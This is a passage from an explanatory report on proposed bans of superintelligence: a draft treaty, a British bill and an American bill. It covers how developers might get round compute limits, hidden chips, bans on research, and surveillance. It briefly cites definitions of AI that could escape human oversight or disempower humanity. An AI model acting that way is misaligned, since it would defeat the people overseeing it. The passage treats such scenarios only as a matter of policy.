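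### Learning from models that already exist

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a new model on an old model's answers. The new model learns from worked examples instead of discovering everything from raw text, and the compute used to train the old model doesn't count towards the new run.

Governments couldn't easily close this route by withdrawing the old models, because companies have already published the weights (the final parameter values) of many of them. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. The treaty instead limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Nobody would check new runs below 10²² FLOP, but above that developers would have to show inspectors their training data,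 and the inspectors should notice a large collection of another model's answers.

Distillation seems better suited to spreading existing abilities than to creating new ones, since the student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do. It would help a small developer approach the level of today's best models, but may not take anyone far beyond it. The risk grows if governments delay a ban, because any stronger model that developers train in the meantime could later be used as a teacher.

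### More computing when the model is used

Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it work on a problem for longer. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps, try different approaches and check the results before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from the first such models was equivalent to using about ten times the pre-training compute. That equals about two years of algorithmic progress at a rate of 3x a year. However, each answer costs considerably more to produce.

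Companies could still use existing models for AI research if only training were limited. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let them run those models indefinitely, on any number of monitored chips. Scher and colleagues accepted this risk because they thought the models of August 2025 weren't obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much. They said the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that the technical situation could get worse if governments waited.

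A model still needs many chips to do a lot of reasoning. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it has a very large amount of computing power for reasoning, most people could run it that way only in places that inspectors already watch. But this use would be harder to police than training. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so inspectors could prevent training by fitting slow cables. They couldn't tell from the cables whether a model was answering customers' questions or designing its successor, so they would have to look at the work itself, which companies and governments would be much less willing to show them.

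### Training spread over many sites

Large training runs normally use one or a few data centres because the chips constantly exchange results. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and share less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, and that training over ordinary Internet connections may be feasible. Barnett adds that leading AI companies and smaller groups were still publishing better methods in 2026.

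A model with 10 billion parameters is much smaller than the leading ones. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the data. Training this model on a trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²² operations (FLOP), which is above the treaty's monitoring level but about a seventeenth of the level it bans.

A developer could evade a limit by splitting up a training run. It could rent computers from several cloud companies and keep each contract below the size that the companies must report, much as money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. It could also link many private groups of 16 chips. The draft treaty forbids this by counting chips that work together as one group wherever they are, but the linked chips would be hard to find.

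A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 1,800 groups of 16 chips, even if slow connections wasted none of their time. If each group independently had a 1% chance of being discovered, at least one would almost certainly be found. But if better algorithms reduced the requirement to 10²⁴ operations, 18 groups would be enough, and the chance that none would be found is 83%. Distributed training is therefore a fairly weak route on its own, but a much stronger one when combined with better algorithms.

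*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. That would be true if any collection of ordinary computers could train a large model, but at present a secret developer still needs many specialised chips. Mueller's objection would become much stronger if training across scattered computers kept improving, and the paper says that large runs could become harder to detect within a decade.

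Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups, lowering the number of chips allowed, or asking Internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The memory limit seems the least intrusive, and the draft treaty already includes a version of it. Traffic monitoring might catch careless developers, but competent ones could probably disguise their traffic.

A developer with enough hidden chips wouldn't need to scatter them. If the estimate of 660,000 illegally imported chips in China is roughly right, those chips could do more than twenty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Governments that expected a ban might also secretly stockpile chips beforehand. A treaty therefore can't rely on tracking only new chips, even though they will soon outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total.

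### What happens when the ban ends?

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would only store up progress, creating what is called an overhang. Factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep developing ideas, so when the pause ended, developers could make in a few months the advances that would otherwise have taken years. People would have less time to notice problems and adapt.

Suppose a company could afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP when a five-year ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP began. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so the same budget would pay for 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the ban ended. The company could then jump to a run 370 times as large as the ban had allowed. If training compute normally grows about fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, that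 jump equals nearly two and a half years of ordinary progress.

Better algorithms would add less to the jump at the end of a ban than people often assume, because developers could use most of them below the ceiling as soon as they were discovered, so those gains would arrive during the ban. The exception is algorithms that help only in large runs, which would make the first run after the ban more powerful than expected for its size. But researchers would have trouble finding these without large runs to test them in.

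An overhang is also a weaker objection to a ban than it seems. Without the ban, developers would have had the same chips after five years and probably better algorithms, so they could have trained a model at least as capable as the one they trained when the ban ended. The ban would still have delayed models that capable, though anyone who expects people to learn mainly from each new generation of models would worry about the sudden jump afterwards.

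Governments could make the jump smaller by raising the ceiling in stages. If the ceiling rose by a factor of ten a year, going from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁶ would take about two and a half years, leaving time to examine the models at each stage. Governments could also limit the supply of chips. The draft treaty would let the United States and China cap annual production at enough to replace old chips and expand the stock a little. Since AI chips usually last only a few years, such a cap would keep the stock from growing much.

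A staged return works only if everyone waits for it. A country that left the treaty could use its existing data centres straight away, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might leave others little time to intervene. They considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips because existing AI is so useful, and because they were optimistic that inspections and a credible threat of enforcement would be enough. Iran's return to enrichment suggests that keeping the chips is a considerable risk, since Iran had also kept its plants and the people who knew how to run them.

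## Can AI research itself be forbidden?

Scher and colleagues want governments to restrict AI research as well as computing. They argue that AI improves through both, so limiting only one lets capability grow through the other. Under a treaty that restricts only computing, researchers could go on finding better algorithms, and a country that kept its chips could then leave in a much stronger position. If governments freeze only algorithms and training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, developers will have about a thousand times as much after five years and can run the old methods on a larger scale.

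Somebody could also build advanced AI without deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading models, in which a computer adjusts the numbers in a large artificial neural network. Scher and colleagues think other methods would probably need much less computing, so limits on chips wouldn't stop anyone who got one to work. Human learning is some evidence that more efficient methods exist, since a teenager has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while developers train leading models on trillions. But this doesn't show when anyone will find such a method, and researchers have tried alternatives to deep learning for decades with much less success. If one did work, inspectors watching data centres might get no warning.

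### A list of forbidden research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over unmonitored sites or get round the computing limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, would stay legal as long as it doesn't bring general AI closer to superintelligence. An office set up under the treaty would divide the restricted work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research, and could move the boundary as the field changed. Governments would have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited research. These rules would also cover a company in one country that hires someone in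 a second country to operate chips in a third.

Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so they would monitor researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted work or now do something close to it, and track where they are employed. Auditors would work inside the riskiest organisations, and governments could offer whistleblowers money and asylum. The list of approved methods for medium-sized training runs would also help, because a new technique in one of those runs would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

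A ban on AI research is practical only if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, and the top conferences draw about 70,000 people. But millions or even tens of millions know the technical basics.

The lower figures seem reasonable for today's methods, since few people have ever carried out a very large training run. They are less reassuring for other methods, because if a ban made large runs impossible, the people to watch might be mathematicians or neuroscientists who had never worked for an AI company.

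Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. In 1994 an international centre began funding peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists, partly so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. AI researchers would cost more. If each were paid, say, $1 million a year, keeping 5,000 of them in other work would cost $5 billion a year, which a group of rich countries could afford.

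Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea" and that the limits may have to be fairly broad within AI. They also acknowledge that their plan would give up some useful technology, could expose secrets to foreign inspectors, and would create powers that governments might abuse. It might also fail, because leaders who came to suspect a secret project might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

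### The British bill

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the House of Commons to ban superintelligence in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The clauses described here are from the May 2026 draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The definition of superintelligence barely changed before the bill reached Parliament, with "capabilities" becoming "capability" in the version quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*

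Clause 3 defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A system that was good at little except hacking might qualify if it could shut down the police, but being better than every human mathematician wouldn't be enough on its own.

Nobody can test for that ability before the system exists, so the draft also controls three kinds of precursor. Ministers must regulate the precursors listed in the table and can add others.

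| Precursor | What the draft names | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from equipment made mainly for AI | Suppliers that ministers designate record who uses it and report to the government; no fixed limit |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions against material improvements; improving a skill on purpose is a crime |
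| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Nobody may pursue it |

The rules on skills may have the widest effect. An improvement is "material" if an expert would see a meaningful increase in what the system can do. Britain's AI minister told Parliament that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, nearly every new leading model would count as a material improvement.

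A developer who wasn't trying to make an AI better at hacking could still be guilty of recklessness. Clause 8 presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever one of the skills materially improves, although prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person wouldn't have gone ahead. A company that deliberately trained an AI to break into banks' computers to help the banks fix weaknesses would face greater legal risk, because good intentions are no defence under the draft. The bill therefore looks closer to a freeze on general-purpose AI in Britain than its title suggests.

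Clause 14 makes it a crime to pursue automated AI research, which the draft defines as AI systems doing a substantial part of the work with "material autonomy". That work includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, running whole research projects, and designing AI chips. But a system has material autonomy only if no person specified or approved its plans before each important stage, so a company might avoid the ban by having an employee approve every stage in a few seconds. The clause on skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the clause on automated research has no such wording.

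People could still look for better algorithms themselves, as long as they didn't deliberately improve the four skills or act recklessly about superintelligence. The draft treaty would prohibit much of that work.

Clause 7 deals with adjacent fields. Somebody charged with intentionally developing superintelligence, or helping to develop it, can't defend themselves by showing that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A drug company, for example, couldn't excuse building a forbidden system by saying the purpose was to find medicines. A scientist who helped unknowingly has a separate defence if they can show that they didn't intend to take part, couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

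The maximum penalty for an individual is life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of its forbidden models and equipment. Automated AI research carries the same penalties, but a company that only neglects the precautions on skills faces a fine that ministers would set. The main prohibitions also apply to the government.

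They don't apply to work done wholly outside Britain. A London laboratory could move its research abroad, and the draft would do little to stop it beyond requiring ministers to seek a worldwide ban and hold an international meeting every six months.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version (H.R. 10538) the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules.

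The pause covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. This threshold is ten times the ceiling in the draft treaty, and the head of the department would adjust it every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that hadn't yet been released. The ban on modification and fine-tuning would stop companies from improving their existing large models with a little extra training, which a limit on new training runs alone would allow.

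Tying the pause to staffing makes its length uncertain. AI companies would want the department to open quickly, with rules they could accept. A president who disliked the department could staff it with people who wanted weak rules. Congress could prolong the pause, if it liked it, by withholding money for staff.

The wording of the permanent ban is less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued before the bill was introduced, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count. The Standard describes the first test as surpassing human abilities in *most* fields. The difference matters because today's leading models arguably already match people at a broad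 range of tasks, though they don't surpass them in most fields.

The bill would also restrict systems that could help somebody create superintelligence, which include some research tools. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government forces a company to dissolve. Some offenders could instead receive a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reports. Like the British bill, this bill would make a worldwide ban official policy, and it lists export controls among the ways to achieve one.

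### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Neither bill had become law. In Britain, a bill from an individual MP rarely passes without government support. On the day Sobel introduced his, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support it. The government was exploring narrower measures. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

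The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first proper debate, for 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. MPs probably didn't debate it that day, since five days later Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described another MP's forthcoming debate as the first on the subject.

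The debate in Britain has moved towards the bill's concerns but not its remedy. At the end of November Burnham warned that AI able to improve itself without human direction would be a dangerous "tipping point". He proposed four international guardrails, including independent checks on developers but not a ban, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A Commons committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training, as Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports. Such a regulator could stop a particular project without Parliament first defining superintelligence, but it would have to recognise the danger in time.

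In the United States, both versions of the bill were still in committee. Democrats won the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Sanders again demanded a pause and a ban in a Senate speech on 2 December. But unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, they would be short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and well short of the two thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. President Trump has ruled out requiring companies to get a licence before they release a model.

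AI companies have also begun to propose limits. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called that week for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new leading model in research to improve its successors. ControlAI's draft would forbid that use altogether if the model worked with enough autonomy.

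### Three adjacent fields

Brain emulation, brain-inspired hardware and narrow scientific AI could each bring superintelligence closer, and a law about chatbots might not cover them. The table shows how the three proposals would probably apply to each technology.

| Field | Draft treaty | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | Allowed for now; the treaty's organisation could restrict it later | A working emulation probably counts as AI (clause 2); ministers could name the research an accelerant (clause 6) | Probably outside the pause; the ban could cover a finished emulation |
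| Brain-inspired hardware | Designing more efficient AI chips is restricted | Suppliers could have to report on chips made mainly for AI (clauses 4 and 12); people may still design them | The pause applies if training on it reaches 10²⁵ countable operations |
| Narrow scientific AI | Allowed if it doesn't advance general AI, subject to the computing limits | Legal unless it improves a listed skill or automates AI research (clauses 5–7 and 13–14) | Legal below 10²⁵ operations unless it could help create superintelligence |

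Brain emulation is a long way from working. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation based on the map correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding. In 2025 another team published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how each neuron behaves.

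Clause 2 of the British draft is broad enough to cover a working emulation, because it counts any system as AI if it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers didn't fully specify. A brain map doesn't adapt, so scientists could probably continue mapping brains until ministers named emulation as an accelerant. In the American bill, the limit on training may be the wrong measure, because an emulation copies what a brain has already learned and its makers might need little training compute. A faithful emulation of one ordinary person would match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it could be illegal under Sanders and Casar's summary even though it would be no cleverer than that person.

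Brain-inspired chips already exist but are not widely used. Their artificial neurons are active only when they have a signal to pass on, which can save a lot of electricity. Hala Point, a research machine Intel announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. The leading AI companies still train their models on conventional chips.

If more efficient chips became good enough to train large models, a secret data centre would use less power and be harder to find. This is one reason the draft treaty restricts more efficient chips of every kind. The British draft would let people keep designing them and would forbid only autonomous design by AI systems. The American limit counts integer and floating-point operations. This works for digital chips, but some experimental chips calculate with continuously varying electrical currents and don't perform separate operations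 that an inspector could count.

Narrow scientific AI has come much further. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2, a model of DNA with 40 billion parameters. Training it on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb, which is a fifth of the American threshold but twice the treaty's ceiling. Scher and colleagues want explicit exceptions for safe, specialised AI, and a model like Evo 2 would need one.

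It isn't obvious that it should get one. A model that helps design useful DNA might also help design a dangerous virus. Evo 2 lacks the dangerous-technology skill listed in the British draft, because a scientist has to direct it, but clause 13 also requires developers to manage abilities that could carry over to a listed skill. It also requires them to filter dangerous material out of their training data. Evo 2's developers had already left out viruses that infect humans and other animals, so for models like this one the law would mostly make good practice compulsory.

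The harder cases are general systems that companies sell for science. An AI that can plan and run a chemistry project may need only different instructions to run an AI research project. A law could forbid that use, but an inspector would have to look at what the system was doing to tell the two apart.

### Vague laws and free speech

The two versions of the American definition show how hard superintelligence is to define. Sobel and ControlAI have also used two definitions. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal, which covered AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". The later bill drops the international stability test and focuses on whether the AI can defeat the authorities. Lawyers could spend years arguing about systems that meet one definition but not the other, and under the British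 bill the result might determine whether a defendant is imprisoned for life.

Supporters can reply that a ban defined by effect is hard to evade, and that developers would mostly follow the more detailed rules on precursors. Under the British draft, ministers would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces the danger and why the rules restrict no more than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

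This would help companies considerably, but they could still be prosecuted, because under clause 8 following the precautions doesn't prove that a developer was careful. Ignoring them is normally enough to establish recklessness. A limit on training compute, such as the American pause, is clearer but easier to avoid.

Forbidding people to publish or teach research raises a more basic objection, because many countries protect free speech. The American encryption cases never settled how far the government can restrict source code. Scher and colleagues cite an older precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the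 case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law was constitutional.

That makes it a weak precedent for AI research. Most people can see why a government would keep a bomb design secret. But an algorithm that makes training cheaper also has many harmless uses, so a court would probably want to know why the government had to suppress it for everyone. The British draft mentions free expression only in its definition of manipulation and has no general exception for publishing research.

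Governments could avoid some of this by restricting money and jobs. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep a respectable job. Rules on employment and large training runs would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on papers. But a government would have to forbid private spending as well as withhold public money. American stem cell scientists recovered when private donors funded them, and AI companies already pay for most of the leading research themselves.

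### What would people lose?

Using OECD productivity estimates, the Commons committee calculated that AI could make Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Opponents of a ban can fairly ask who would bear the loss of that growth. But the figure covers AI in general, and much of the gain could presumably come from businesses making better use of existing systems, which neither bill would forbid.

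The larger loss might be benefits nobody can estimate yet, such as cures that only a much more capable AI would find. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up some of these, and think a 10% chance of human extinction would be enough to justify it. Anyone who agrees about the 10% will find the argument hard to resist. Someone who puts the danger at one in a million has much less reason to accept decades without such cures. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the danger, and the size of the loss matters mainly to people whose estimates fall in between.

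The British draft could also do unnecessary harm by discouraging improvements that have little to do with superintelligence. A model that is better at managing a company's finances may also be better at acquiring money for itself. Ministers could write the precautions narrowly enough to allow improvements in financial management, but a cautious company might abandon that work before it knows what the precautions allow.

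### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose argued that a lasting ban would need something like a global police state. (This is a different Barnett from the one at MIRI.) Computers and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous AI would become cheaper to build each year. Eventually a small group could build it almost anywhere, and one country that refused to cooperate could make the ban ineffective. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people everywhere.

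In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger cites the American nuclear industry as an example of a technology that regulators held back without creating a dystopia. Power companies obeyed because they needed permits, investors and customers, and AI companies need much the same things.

Heninger is right about a ban on large, visible companies. His example of nuclear power is less helpful for the later stage that worries Barnett and Belrose, because small groups can't build nuclear power stations. Drugs are a better comparison for that stage, since small groups can make them almost anywhere and heavy policing hasn't stopped the trade. A ban on AI research could likewise lead to intrusive enforcement and still fail.

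The surveillance a ban needs depends mainly on how many people could break it. If one inspector can track 50 researchers, following the 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies would take 100 inspectors, and following everyone who attends the top conferences would take 1,400. If dangerous research became possible for ten million people with basic training, following them at the same ratio would take 200,000 inspectors, more than all the police officers in England and Wales. Most of the people being watched would have done nothing wrong.

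Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative could be worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they think between one and ten people might end up with more power than any government has had. They also point out that the American government already inspects nuclear plants, controls exports and conducts extensive surveillance. These examples show that democracies can live with some of these powers, but not that they could safely add all of the new ones. Interviewing a few thousand specialists is much less intrusive than searching private computers.

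The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what would happen if research continued. Scher and colleagues also expect ordinary computers to become dangerous eventually if algorithms keep improving, and they say monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They want to forbid the research while it still depends on few people, so that governments never have a reason to monitor ordinary computers. The plan could work for a decade or two without anything like a police state, but it would become much harder to sustain if somebody made the crucial discovery in secret or in a field nobody had thought to watch.
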